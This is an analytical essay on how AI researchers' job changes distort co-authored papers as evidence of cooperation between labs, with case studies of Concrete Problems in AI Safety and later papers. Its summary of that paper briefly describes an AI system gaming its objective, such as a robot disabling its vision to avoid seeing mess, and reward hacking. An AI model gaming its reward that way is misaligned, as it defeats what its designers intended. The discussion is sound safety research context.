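# Job Changes by AI Researchers and What Co-Authored Papers Show About Cooperation Between Laboratories

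## What a shared paper is taken to show, and how a job change misleads

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta compete for customers and researchers, but they also publish scientific papers, and occasionally a paper names two competitors. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, for example, named Google and OpenAI in 2016. Readers often take such a paper as a sign that the two companies work together, or at least that knowledge passes between them. But AI researchers change employers often, and a paper that two colleagues wrote at one company may come out after one of them has left for a competitor. The paper then names both companies, although the work was done at only one.

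Bibliometricians, who study publications statistically, have argued for decades over what an author's address means. They mostly had universities in mind, but the difficulties they found also apply to companies.

### What analysts read from a byline

The byline is the list of authors at the top of a paper. The byline affiliation is the institution named beside each author or in a footnote, normally the author's employer. One early use of the affiliation was to show readers where to write to an author for a copy of an article. ISI (1976), the firm that produced the Science Citation Index, estimated that readers sent 5 to 10 million of these requests a year. It added that administrators and planners needed the addresses to know what research was going on where.

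Much of the study of scientific collaboration now depends on that second use. Olechnicka, Ploszaj and Celińska-Janowicz explain in *The Geography of Scientific Collaboration* that surveys and interviews are usually limited in scope, expensive and hard to compare. Publication records cover far more people for less money, and analysts can collect them without disturbing anyone's work. Official statistics also use these records. The National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators 2018*, a US government report, files each article under its year of publication. It counts an article as the work of multiple institutions if the article lists two or more institutional addresses, regardless of who employed the authors while they did the research.

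The same rule, applied to AI, defines a cross-lab paper as one whose byline names at least two competing AI developers. Analysts draw two conclusions from such papers. The first is arranged cooperation, meaning that the employers agreed to pool staff, data, computing power or money, or announced a joint project. The second is knowledge flow, meaning that people at one company have learned something that people at the other already knew, whether or not their managers intended it. The co-authorship signal is the inference from a cross-lab paper to either conclusion.

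Two companies might put their names to a joint policy paper without exchanging any technical information. A company might also learn a great deal from a competitor by hiring one of its engineers, even if the two companies have no agreement and publish nothing together.

Katz and Martin (1997), in *What is Research Collaboration?*, separated collaboration between individuals from collaboration between institutions and between countries. They showed that institutions can appear to collaborate when no two individuals have done so, for example when a researcher with two posts writes a paper alone and lists both. For AI companies, it matters at least as much that two individuals can collaborate without their institutions having decided to. Co-authorship also has faults unrelated to job changes. Paul-Hus, Mongeon and colleagues (2016), in *The sum of it all*, recount that some people sign papers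 to which they contributed nothing, while many real contributors are never listed as authors.

### A shared past as the common cause

Suppose two people work together at one company for three years, and then one of them joins a competitor. Their personal tie and their shared methods, working habits and half-finished ideas make a joint paper likely. Because of the move, that paper would list both companies, even though neither company chose to work with the other.

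The pattern is familiar from international science. In *How "international" is international research collaboration?*, Gök and Karaulova (2023) draw on earlier studies to describe what they call path dependence, in which researchers sometimes keep working together after one of them moves abroad because they value a productive partnership more than they mind the distance. A bibliometric count records the result as collaboration between two countries, even though the partnership began when both researchers worked in the same place.

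When a researcher changes jobs, the move and the researcher's past work with former colleagues confound the question of whether the two companies cooperate. A confounder is a common cause of two things that makes one look like the cause of, or evidence for, the other. Here, the shared past leads to joint papers and also makes the two laboratories more alike, because the researcher keeps using the old methods and citing the old colleagues. An analyst who sees that laboratories with many joint papers also work in similar ways may conclude that the companies cooperate closely, when both the papers and the similarity come from people who used to work together.

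The same point holds for a single paper, with no second measurement in play. A cross-lab paper supports the hypothesis of cooperation only so far as it is likelier with cooperation than without it. In symbols, the weight of the evidence is the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{shared paper} \mid \text{the companies cooperate})}{P(\text{shared paper} \mid \text{they do not})}.$$

If researchers rarely changed jobs, the denominator of this fraction would be close to zero and one shared paper would be strong evidence of cooperation. Where people move every few years, departures alone will produce shared papers, so the denominator rises and the ratio falls towards one, where a shared paper is no evidence at all. The rate of job changes therefore matters even when judging a single paper whose history is unknown.

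If the question is instead whether knowledge travels between laboratories, the job change is the channel. If Ito leaves for a competitor, she takes everything she learned in her old job with her. An analyst who cleans the data by excluding every paper with a mover among its authors also excludes the flow of knowledge the analysis was meant to measure.

Even so, the paper is a poor record of that flow of knowledge. Ito brought the knowledge to her new employer when she started work there, perhaps a year before the paper appeared, and would have done so even if she had never published again. It also moved mainly from the old employer to the new one, which a byline listing both companies doesn't show. Her employment history would have shown the transfer sooner.

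A project that former colleagues begin after one of them has moved is different, because each is now learning new things from someone at a competitor, possibly for years. Knowledge can pass both ways between the companies, but this is not arranged cooperation unless the employers agreed to it. A company that lets its employee sign the paper has at least tolerated the work, which is some evidence of cooperation but falls far short of showing a partnership. To identify such papers, an analyst must choose a look-back window, which is the number of years that a shared employer still counts as a connection after the move. A one-year window will miss slow projects, while a fifteen-year window will include pairs who barely overlapped and met again by chance.

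### Three ways to miscount two laboratories

Two hypothetical researchers, Ito and Weber, run a set of experiments together at Lab A from January to June 2023. In July Ito takes a job at Lab B. They submit the paper in September, and a conference publishes it in May 2024, listing Weber at Lab A and Ito at Lab B. This is a carried-over paper, meaning one that its authors began while they shared an employer and that appeared after one of them had left. The byline gives their correct affiliations as of May 2024, but it would be a mistake to read it as a record of where the research took place. Ito and Weber may have exchanged a few emails about the reviewers' comments after Ito moved, but nobody would call that a joint project of Lab A and Lab B.

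Ito also finishes a small paper on her own. She lists both labs because she did the work at Lab A and is now employed by Lab B. A program that counts addresses will record a collaboration between two institutions, although the paper has only one author. Olechnicka and colleagues warn that an author may list two addresses because they hold two posts at once or moved while preparing the paper, and that analysts can mistake either for collaboration.

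Bibliometricians have measured how common double addresses are, but not how many of them result from moves. In *Addresses on papers*, a message to a mailing list, Katz (2012) reported that the 1997 work with Martin found more institutions than authors on 5–14% of papers in the Science Citation Index. This is a minimum for the share of papers with a doubly affiliated author. If every institution belongs to a listed author and there are more institutions than authors, at least one author must have two. The test misses other cases, since a paper with five authors and three addresses may also include someone with two.

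Hottenrott, Rose and Lawson (2019), in *The Rise of Multiple Institutional Affiliations in Academia*, examined each author's addresses in some 22 million articles from 1996 to 2019. By 2019, almost one article in three had at least one author with several affiliations, and the share of authors who listed more than one had risen from about 10% to 16%. They also give an example of how this can distort article counts. University U has four researchers, institute R has two and college C has three, and each researcher writes one article. If two of U's researchers add R as a second address, R's count rises from two to four and passes C's, even though nobody has written anything more.

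Gök and Karaulova studied 14,476 papers from 2015 that listed an address in Russia and another abroad, which is how international collaborations are usually counted. Of these, 21% counted only because at least one author listed addresses both in Russia and abroad. In another 15.9%, the only collaborators abroad were researchers of Russian heritage, which the study inferred from their names. Shared heritage is a much looser tie than a shared employer, so the second figure is only weak evidence of how many partnerships grow out of earlier ties.

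None of these rates should be applied to AI companies. Universities gain from second affiliations because rankings count papers by address, and Hottenrott and colleagues link the rise in these affiliations partly to competitive funding schemes that reward such counts. OpenAI and Google do not compete in university rankings. The academic figures do show that counting addresses can create apparent collaborations on a scale of one in five, in a large and carefully cleaned set of papers.

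The last error can occur even when the byline is correct. Ito and Weber published an earlier paper in 2021, when both worked at Lab A, and the byline gives Lab A for each. In 2025 an analyst uses online profiles to list AI researchers with their present employers, then matches papers to the list by author. This method, called current-employer coding, assigns every past paper to the employer its author has today. Because Ito now works at Lab B, the 2021 paper is recorded as a collaboration between Lab A and Lab B, even though Lab B may not have existed in 2021. If Weber later leaves Lab A for Lab C, the next edition of the dataset will show the same paper as a link between B and C and omit Lab A, where the two did all the work.

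Each error needs a different remedy. Reading the printed byline corrects current-employer coding, but it doesn't help with a carried-over paper, where the printed byline itself causes the error. To detect one author with two employers, an analyst needs to know which address belongs to which name, and older records often don't show this. ISI complained in 1976 that when a paper had three authors and two addresses, nobody could tell where the second author worked. It planned to stop tagging the connections between authors and addresses because journals made the work too expensive. To correct for a carried-over paper, an analyst needs to know when the authors did the research and where they worked at the time.

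A few misread papers can matter a good deal, because the counts between any two laboratories are small. One common measure of how closely two institutions are linked, Salton's cosine, divides their joint papers by the square root of the product of their collaborative totals:

$$S = \frac{P_{AB}}{\sqrt{P_A \, P_B}}$$

Suppose Lab A has 40 papers with outside partners, Lab B has 10, and they share 4. Then $S = 4/\sqrt{400} = 0.20$. If 3 of the 4 shared papers exist only because Ito changed jobs, they should be subtracted from all three counts, which gives $S = 1/\sqrt{37 \times 7}$, or about 0.06. Ito's job change therefore accounted for more than two thirds of the original value of $S$.

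### Three dates for one paper

Whether a carried-over paper counts as cross-lab depends on affiliation dating, the choice of the date at which to read off an author's employer. Analysts often make this choice without noticing. A paper has a work date, the period in which the authors did the research; a submission date, when they sent it to a journal or conference; and a publication date. For the experiments of early 2023, the work date puts both authors at Lab A, while the submission date, in September, and the publication date put one at Lab A and the other at Lab B. If Ito had left in November instead, only the publication date would have made the paper cross-lab, even though the research would have been the same.

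A job change can also hide cooperation between laboratories. Suppose Lab A and Lab B agree on a joint project, with one researcher from each. If the researcher from Lab B moves to Lab A before the paper comes out and lists only the new employer, the byline names only Lab A, and the paper is not counted as cooperation. Removing carried-over papers is therefore not enough to correct the total. An analyst who uses each researcher's affiliation at the time of the work should expect to lose some cross-lab papers and gain a few.

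Even the work date does not always settle which address a paper should carry. In the mailing-list discussion to which Katz replied, one contributor proposed using the address of the institution that was home to the research. Benjamin Bowman, of the Max Planck Institute for Biochemistry, asked whether "home" meant the place where the experiments ran, the institution that paid for them, or both. He also asked which address a scientist should give when working full-time at one institute and doing the research as a guest at another. Burrell (2012) described a more unusual case in *Addresses on papers*, a reply to Bowman. Burrell had no affiliation after retiring from the University of Manchester and gave a home address on papers, so Ballabeg, on the Isle of Man, appeared on a map of world science.

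Journals differ over which address they want, so the printed affiliation does not settle Bowman's question. Funding acknowledgements sometimes help. Gök and Karaulova examined the funding of papers that counted as international only because an author listed two addresses. More than 60% acknowledged foreign funding and 35% Russian funding, so they inferred that the research had probably taken place outside Russia. Company researchers may have no grant to acknowledge, so when they did the work has to be established from early drafts, their own accounts and the dates on which they changed jobs.

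## The six authors of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that an AI system's designers did not intend. Its running example is a cleaning robot. If the robot's designers reward it only for moving a box across a room, it may knock over a vase on the way. If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision. The paper reviews earlier research on five such problems and suggests experiments others could run.

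The paper is a good test of what co-authorship shows about cooperation between laboratories, because its byline named two competing companies and five of its six authors later worked at an AI company other than the institution listed beside their names. Their moves are fairly easy to trace, since most have personal web pages and OpenAI used to announce new staff on its website.

### How the two companies announced the paper

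The authors posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 21 June 2016 and a second version on 25 July. The byline lists Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. It lists John Schulman at OpenAI, then a nonprofit about six months old, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at UC Berkeley. Asterisks mark Amodei and Olah as equal contributors.

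On the day the paper appeared, OpenAI announced it in *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016). OpenAI called it a "cross-institutional collaboration", credited Google Brain's researchers with leading it, and invited readers with ideas for another joint paper to get in touch. A day later, Olah wrote on Google's research blog, in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), that scientists at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley had collaborated on the paper.

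The paper counts as arranged cooperation because both employers announced the joint work. The companies don't seem to have arranged much, though. Writing a review doesn't require shared data or computing power, and neither company mentioned sharing any. The authors thank the Google Brain team for "encouraging us to publish this work", which sounds like a company approving of something its employees had started.

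Amodei's account fits that reading. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, Conn (2016) introduced an interview for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology. Seth Baum, the director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, asked Amodei how the paper came about. Amodei recalled finding research on how AI systems fail scattered across fields that had little to do with one another, and wanting to bring it together with an agenda for new work. His co-authors turned out to share that view. Part of the material came from outside both companies. The authors say that informal writings by two of them inspired parts of the paper. One of these was Christiano's blog, and the other was probably an essay on AI safety that Steinhardt posted online in June 2015.

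Some of the exchange between companies appears in the acknowledgements rather than the byline. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" thanks Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI for feedback or discussions, along with Shane Legg of DeepMind, which Google owned but ran separately from Google Brain. The acknowledgements therefore reveal more than the affiliations about whether ideas were passing between these laboratories in 2016.

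Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk, wrote in the week the paper was published that four of the six authors were its friends and technical advisors. It didn't say which four, but Steinhardt mentions part-time consulting for it in *Jacob Steinhardt*. People who advised the same funder could easily have written this paper together whoever employed them, and their connection could have helped some of them find their next jobs. This is another confounder, and researchers can't correct for it using employment records because the records wouldn't show it.

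### Christiano's two places of work

Christiano and Brockman signed OpenAI's announcement, although Brockman was not an author of the paper and Schulman, the only author listed with OpenAI, did not sign. The announcement begins "We (along with researchers from Berkeley and Stanford) are co-authors". Christiano was the only Berkeley researcher on the byline, so he is included in both the "we" and the "researchers from Berkeley".

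Christiano was working at both Berkeley and OpenAI. In an undated *Team update* that seems to come from before August 2016, Brockman welcomed him to OpenAI and described him as a PhD student at Berkeley. Another OpenAI *Team update*, from what must be January 2017, lists him among the "former OpenAI interns" who had joined full-time since the previous update. So in June 2016 he was a doctoral student with an internship at OpenAI, and could reasonably sign a blog post for the company.

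The paper's acknowledgements explain why the byline lists only Berkeley for Christiano. A grant from the Future of Life Institute supported him, and he did "a minority of the work" at OpenAI and as a contractor for Theiss Research, a nonprofit research organisation. Berkeley is the correct address if an address should show where an author did most of the work, and if Christiano did most of his there. But the byline leaves out a second link between Google and OpenAI. If Christiano had listed both Berkeley and OpenAI, a program that counts affiliations would have found two OpenAI authors instead of one.

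Most of the errors in the previous section suggest cooperation where there was none, but the byline of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is accurate and still understates it. Internships probably cause the same problem in other papers, because a student who spends a summer at a company may list the university, the company or both. A reader who sees only "UC Berkeley" can't tell that the student worked at OpenAI.

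### Amodei's move in the summer of 2016

Amodei left Google for OpenAI within weeks of the paper's publication. In an interview published a year later, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), he said he had joined OpenAI around July 2016.

Other documents narrow down the date of Amodei's move a little. OpenAI welcomed him in a post that also introduced Jack Clark, a journalist joining the company. Business Insider, in *A Bloomberg tech journalist is leaving…* (2016), reported on that post and on Clark's 16 August tweet about his new job, so OpenAI had announced both of them by about then. On 31 August, Conn introduced Amodei as someone who had published the paper at Google Brain and had "recently moved" to OpenAI. In the same interview, Amodei spoke of OpenAI "before I joined" when listing his co-authors, so he was not yet there when the group wrote the paper.

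| Date in 2016 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 June | First version of the paper; OpenAI credits Google Brain with leading it |
| Around July | Amodei joins OpenAI, by his own recollection |
| 25 July | Second version, with Amodei still at Google Brain |
| About 16 August | OpenAI has welcomed Amodei publicly |
| 31 August | Interview describes Amodei as recently moved |

The first version therefore appeared before the move. The second may have appeared before or after it, since "around July" is too vague to tell. If Amodei had already left by 25 July, the authors kept the affiliation he had when he did the work. Many authors would have updated it, and the second version would then have listed two people at OpenAI and two at Google for the same research.

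Amodei may already have been talking to OpenAI about a job while writing with Schulman and Christiano, since people rarely change jobs on a few days' notice. No such talks appear in the documents. If they took place, the joint paper would have resulted partly from recruitment, and it would be hard to separate the cooperation from the job change even in this fairly clear case.

A program could also easily get these affiliations wrong by relying on Conn's transcript. Amodei evidently named each outside co-author's institution before the person, pairing Berkeley with Christiano, Stanford with Steinhardt and OpenAI with Schulman. The transcriber misplaced the commas, so the printed sentence puts Christiano at Stanford and Steinhardt at OpenAI, and leaves Schulman without an employer. A program reading it would correctly count one author at OpenAI but would identify him as Steinhardt instead of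 Schulman.

Amodei's next work is better evidence than the byline that knowledge moved between companies. In January 2017 he presented the paper's five problems in slides under OpenAI's name, *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe* (Amodei, 2017). The slides then discuss three of the problems in Universe, OpenAI's software for training AI systems on large numbers of computer games: reward hacking (scoring well by a route the designer didn't want), safe exploration (learning without doing damage in the process) and distributional shift (meeting conditions unlike those in training). Amodei told Wiblin that he had seen Universe as a place to study safety, where one could, for example, train a system on one racing game and watch how it misbehaved in another.

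Half a year after three Google employees and their co-authors had set out a research agenda, one of the three, Amodei, was pursuing it at OpenAI. His move was not the only reason OpenAI worked on these problems, since the paper was public and OpenAI had said on the day of publication that it was already building some of them into Gym, another of its training tools. But Amodei brought whatever he had learned while writing the paper, including ideas that had not gone into it.

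### Where the six authors went

Amodei stayed at OpenAI until the end of 2020. OpenAI (2020) announced the departure on 29 December, and in 2021 Amodei and several former colleagues founded Anthropic, a competitor. Amodei has since written about seeing first-hand the research into the inner workings of neural networks at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Olah passed through the same three companies. His own page, *Christopher Olah*, says that he worked at Google Brain, led interpretability research at OpenAI, and co-founded Anthropic, but gives no dates. IQ.wiki's *Chris Olah* dates his time at Google Brain to 2014–2018 and at OpenAI to 2018–2020. A wiki is a weak source for this, but the order agrees with Olah's own page.

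Schulman remained at OpenAI the longest. He left for Anthropic in August 2024, stayed about six months, and in February 2025 became chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later joined the US government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he is a senior technical adviser. Axios reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) that he joined the foundation's board and its safety and security committee in September 2026. He kept his government post, but the foundation says that in that role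 he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all evaluations of AI models.

Steinhardt finished a doctorate at Stanford and joined Berkeley's faculty in the autumn of 2019. In between, he planned to spend time at Open Philanthropy and OpenAI. Later biographies confirm the stay at OpenAI but describe his role differently. LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt* calls it a postdoctoral position, while SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt* (2025) calls him a former research scientist. He is still at Berkeley and also runs Transluce, a nonprofit he co-founded in 2024 that builds tools for examining AI systems.

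The career of Mané, who now goes by Dandelion Mané, is the hardest to trace. Protocol Labs' *Dandelion Mane* describes a move from Google Brain to Protocol Labs, where they worked on SourceCred, a system for rewarding contributors to open-source software. It gives no dates, but Mané was publishing notebooks on SourceCred by December 2019. Their GitHub page (teamdandelion) features both SourceCred and TensorBoard, a Google tool for visualising machine learning. None of these profiles lists a later employer.

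### Counting the pairs that span two companies

Six authors make 15 pairs. A pair spans two companies if one author works at one AI developer and the other at a competitor. If $n_j$ is the number of the six who work at developer $j$, the number of such pairs is

$$X = \sum_{j<k} n_j n_k .$$

The count excludes authors at universities, nonprofits and government agencies. The byline places Amodei, Olah and Mané at Google and Schulman at OpenAI, which gives three pairs of authors at different laboratories. The next table repeats the count for six later dates.

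| Author | June 2016 | Dec 2016 | July 2017 | Dec 2019 | Dec 2021 | Dec 2024 | Dec 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Google | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Olah | Google | Google | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Mané | Google | Google | Google | SourceCred | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Schulman | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic | Thinking Machines Lab |
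| Steinhardt | Stanford | Stanford | Stanford | Berkeley | Berkeley | Berkeley, Transluce | Berkeley, Transluce |
| Christiano | Berkeley | Berkeley | OpenAI | OpenAI | Alignment Research Center | US government | US government |
| **Pairs spanning two developers** | 3 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Of these, former colleagues** | 0 | 2 | 2 | – | 2 | – | 2 |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has three cross-lab pairs on its byline, meaning pairs of authors at different developers. Amodei's move raised the number to four, because it left two authors at Google and two at OpenAI. It rose to six when Christiano took a full-time job at OpenAI, then fell to zero after Olah moved and Mané left Google. By the end of 2019, four of the six worked at OpenAI and none at any other developer, so a new paper by all six would not have been a cross-lab paper. The founding of Anthropic restored two cross-lab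 pairs, Schulman with Amodei and Schulman with Olah. These pairs stopped being cross-lab when Schulman joined Anthropic and became cross-lab again when he left.

Several of these numbers depend on judgements that another analyst could make differently, such as whether Christiano's internship counts as a job at OpenAI. If it does, the first two columns become 3 × 2 = 6 and 2 × 3 = 6, and the count stays at six from the day of publication until at least the summer of 2017. In that case, the apparent rise came from ignoring the internship.

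The unknown date of Mané's departure from Google matters even more. For part of 2019, Steinhardt's stay probably brought the number of authors at OpenAI to five. If Mané was still at Google then, there were five pairs between Google and OpenAI, which would suggest a strong link between the two companies. If Mané had left, there were none. The table is also based on the assumptions that Mané was still at Google in July 2017 and has not joined another developer since. A return to Google would add three pairs to each of the last three columns.

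Christiano left OpenAI at some point in 2021. If he was still there when Amodei and Olah started Anthropic, the count was briefly four, which the column for December 2021 does not show.

For 2026 the difficulty is Christiano's board seat. A director who helps to oversee OpenAI is not an employee, and the table treats him as working for the government. But a dataset built from online profiles might well list OpenAI among his current posts. He would then form pairs with Amodei and Olah at Anthropic and with Schulman at Thinking Machines Lab, and the count would go from two to five. (The 2026 figures also assume that Schulman is still at Thinking Machines Lab.)

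### The same paper under later employers

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is still not a carried-over paper. As far as their published careers show, Schulman had never shared an employer with any of the three Google authors, and on 21 June 2016 Amodei was still at Google. The paper had authors at two laboratories while it was being written. Departures could hardly have produced this byline, so by the ratio in the previous section it was good evidence of some cooperation, even without the announcements.

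Coding authors by their current employer is a problem because the result depends on the year. In 2017, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would still have linked Google with OpenAI, but through twice as many pairs of authors as in 2016. In December 2019 it would have been an OpenAI paper with some outside co-authors. It would have linked OpenAI with Anthropic in 2021 and been mainly an Anthropic paper in 2024. Today it would link Anthropic with Thinking Machines Lab, neither of which existed in 2016. Google, which employed half the authors in 2016 and by OpenAI's account led the work, would no longer appear.

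This sort of relabelling can happen even in a careful database. Organisations describe their staff by what they have written, so a paper often becomes associated with its authors' later employers. When OpenAI welcomed Amodei in August 2016, it introduced him as "a main co-author" of the paper, less than two months after crediting Google Brain with leading it. The description was true, and OpenAI mentioned Google Brain in the same paragraph. LawZero says that Steinhardt "wrote" the paper and doesn't mention the other five authors. Google's website lists all six names but no affiliations. Someone who treats everything on that website as Google's work, and then looks up where the authors are now, will find a link between Google and Anthropic that never existed.

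The bottom row of the main table is relevant to any future papers by these people. On the original byline, three pairs spanned two companies, and none of them were former colleagues. In late 2016 and in 2017, two such pairs were, because Amodei had worked with Olah and Mané at Google. From 2021 onwards, every pair spanning two companies had worked together before. This is still true if Christiano's board seat counts as a company affiliation, since he worked at OpenAI at the same time as Amodei, Olah and Schulman.

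If Olah and Schulman had written a paper together in 2022, the byline would have named Anthropic and OpenAI, just as the 2016 byline named Google and OpenAI. But the paper would have been much weaker evidence of cooperation between the laboratories, because the two had been colleagues until about two years earlier and might have been finishing earlier work. The same caution applies to the papers that members of this group later wrote with people at other laboratories.

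A look-back window would catch some of these cases. In 2022, a three-year window would have flagged Olah and Schulman as former colleagues. It would still flag them in late 2026, because both were at Anthropic until early 2025. But it would miss Christiano and Amodei, who last shared an employer in 2020. A ten-year window would catch all of the cases.

Throwing out every paper that such a window flags would be a mistake, though. Amodei and Schulman first wrote together in 2016, when Amodei worked for Google and Schulman for OpenAI. Any paper they write now looks like the work of former colleagues, because they later spent more than four years together at OpenAI.

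## Other AI papers checked against their authors' careers

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had authors at two companies from the start, and its joint byline did not result from a job change. Some other papers continue a partnership that began at one company. Others came out after an author had left for a competitor, and they list either the author's old employer or the new one.

The cases below are hand-picked, so they cannot show how common each pattern is. Their authors' job changes left public traces, and most of the papers concern the safety or security of AI systems. Companies seem more willing to publish on those subjects than on how they train their best models. Measuring frequency would require a random sample. If 30 out of 100 randomly chosen cross-lab papers were carried-over papers, the true share would probably lie between about 21% and 39%.

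### Olah's former colleagues at Google

*Activation Atlas* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, March 2019) presented a way to map what groups of neurons in an image-recognition network respond to. Shan Carter, Zan Armstrong and Ian Johnson worked at Google, and Chris Olah and Ludwig Schubert at OpenAI. This makes six pairs of co-authors from different companies, twice as many as in the 2016 paper.

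A year earlier, Olah, Schubert, Carter and Johnson had all been at Google, where they wrote *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) with three others. Olah and Schubert therefore moved to OpenAI between March 2018 and March 2019. The Distill version of the new paper, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), builds on a technique from *Building Blocks*. Four of the six cross-lab pairs were former colleagues continuing research they had started together at Google.

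According to the contributions statement in *Activation Atlas*, Carter wrote most of the article and ran most of the experiments at Google, and Johnson inspired the original idea. At OpenAI, Schubert helped with the technical work throughout and analysed some of the results, while Olah made "essential technical contributions" and did a good deal of the writing. The statement gives no dates, so some of this work may have happened before Schubert and Olah left Google, but a year is a long time in this field and they probably did much of it afterwards.

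Both employers also acknowledged the collaboration publicly. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes working with researchers at Google and thanks Christian Howard for help with coordination "from the Google side". Carter (2019) likewise credited colleagues at OpenAI in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, on Google's research blog. The paper therefore counts as arranged cooperation by the definition used here. It probably took little arranging, because neither company needed to show the other a private model. The researchers studied InceptionV1, a network well known since it won an image-recognition contest in 2014, and used pictures from ImageNet, a standard research collection. Howard may mainly have coordinated the timing of the two blog posts.

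The byline is good evidence that Google and OpenAI cooperated, but they probably did so because Olah and Schubert changed jobs. Excluding the paper because its authors were former colleagues would mean missing a real case of cooperation, though it would be wrong to count it as a sign that the two companies had sought each other out.

Carter then followed them. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, March 2020) lists Carter at OpenAI, together with Olah, Schubert and the three other authors. Carter and Olah had therefore worked for different companies for two years at most. Their partnership had moved inside one company, so a count of bylines would show a link between Google and OpenAI in 2019 and none in the next paper, even though they were still working together. Bibliometricians have studied whether researchers tend to move towards their co-authors, and Carter's move is one example.

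The group was also connected through Distill, the journal that Olah had co-founded and that published both papers. OpenAI thanks Phillip Isola for serving as the journal's acting editor for the 2019 paper, presumably because the usual editors were too close to it. A shared journal can keep people in contact after they change jobs, but this connection doesn't appear in a list of employers.

### Schulman and Steinhardt, five years later

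*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) sets out a research agenda much as the 2016 paper did, offering a "revised and expanded collection of concrete problems". The byline lists Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt at UC Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini at Google and John Schulman at OpenAI. Schulman and Steinhardt had also co-written the 2016 paper.

Steinhardt and Schulman both worked at OpenAI between the two papers. In a podcast interview, Imbue's *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley*, Steinhardt said that between his doctorate and his Berkeley post he spent four months at Open Philanthropy, took two months of holiday and spent six months at OpenAI. He called the OpenAI stay extremely educational and said it had made him much more interested in large-scale experiments, an interest he took to Berkeley. His partnership with Schulman began before that stay, so a shared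 employer can't explain how it started.

A three-year look-back window would flag Schulman and Steinhardt as former colleagues, but that is no reason to discard the paper. Their pairing doesn't make it a cross-lab paper, because Berkeley isn't an AI developer. The only pair spanning two competing companies is Carlini and Schulman, who had never worked at the same company. Schulman had been at OpenAI since its founding, and Carlini had joined Google straight after finishing a doctorate in 2018. A filter for former colleagues should be applied to the pair that creates the link, not to everyone on the byline.

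All four authors had ties to Berkeley. Hendrycks and Steinhardt were there in 2021, and Carlini and Schulman had both earned their doctorates there. It is hard to say whether Carlini and Schulman overlapped in any meaningful way as students, since they worked on different subjects. Still, the university is at least as likely to explain the group as any dealings between Google and OpenAI.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite OpenAI's paper on its Codex model, which came out in July 2021, so they were still writing some two years after Steinhardt's time at OpenAI. They also discuss problems that arose from recent large models, so the paper was new research rather than work carried over from his time there. Google and OpenAI don't seem to have announced it as a joint effort, and the only funding in the acknowledgements is two fellowships that supported Hendrycks. It looks like four people who knew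 one another's work wrote the paper together, with their employers' permission or at least without their objection. Carlini and Schulman very likely exchanged ideas while they wrote it, but the paper is weak evidence that the companies arranged anything.

### OpenAI papers by people who had left for Anthropic

The Codex paper itself is the clearest carried-over paper of the group. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced a model that writes computer programs. Of its 58 authors, 53 give OpenAI as their address and four give Anthropic: Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Nicholas Joseph and Sam McCandlish. A program that counts pairs of authors would find

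$$53 \times 4 = 212$$

links between OpenAI and Anthropic, against three between Google and OpenAI in the 2016 paper.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" lists Anthropic as an affiliation with the note "Work performed while at OpenAI." If the note is accurate, the paper has no cross-lab pairs. Other details support the note. The team collected its training data in May 2020, when Amodei was still at OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist. An asterisk marks Kaplan as one of six equal contributors, a role that would have been hard to fill while working for a competitor. A version of Codex was also already running in GitHub Copilot, and OpenAI had little reason to develop a commercial product with a new rival.

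The same note appears for Heidy Khlaaf, who had left OpenAI for Zipline, a drone-delivery company. Readers are unlikely to infer from Khlaaf's Zipline address that the two companies were jointly building a programming model. They are more likely to infer this about OpenAI and Anthropic, but only because Anthropic also builds language models.

The paper does not give the dates on which Kaplan, Joseph and McCandlish left OpenAI, so any of them may have commented on drafts after moving to Anthropic in the last few months before it appeared. That would hardly make it a joint project. But four people who had worked on Codex were at Anthropic by the time the paper appeared, so knowledge did move from one laboratory to the other.

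Five months earlier, two of the same people had co-written *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021), which measured how much training on ordinary text helps a model learn the programming language Python. The paper has a similar history but a different byline, on which OpenAI is the only company. A footnote to the names of Kaplan, Tom Henighan and McCandlish reads "Work performed at OpenAI", and a second mark gives Kaplan's other affiliation, Johns Hopkins University.

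The three had presumably left OpenAI by February 2021, soon after Amodei did, since the byline already gives OpenAI as their affiliation and the footnote would be odd if they still worked there. Danny Hernandez, the lead author, has no such footnote but gives a personal email address for correspondence, which might mean that he was also leaving. This is weak evidence, because some people prefer an address they can keep when they change jobs.

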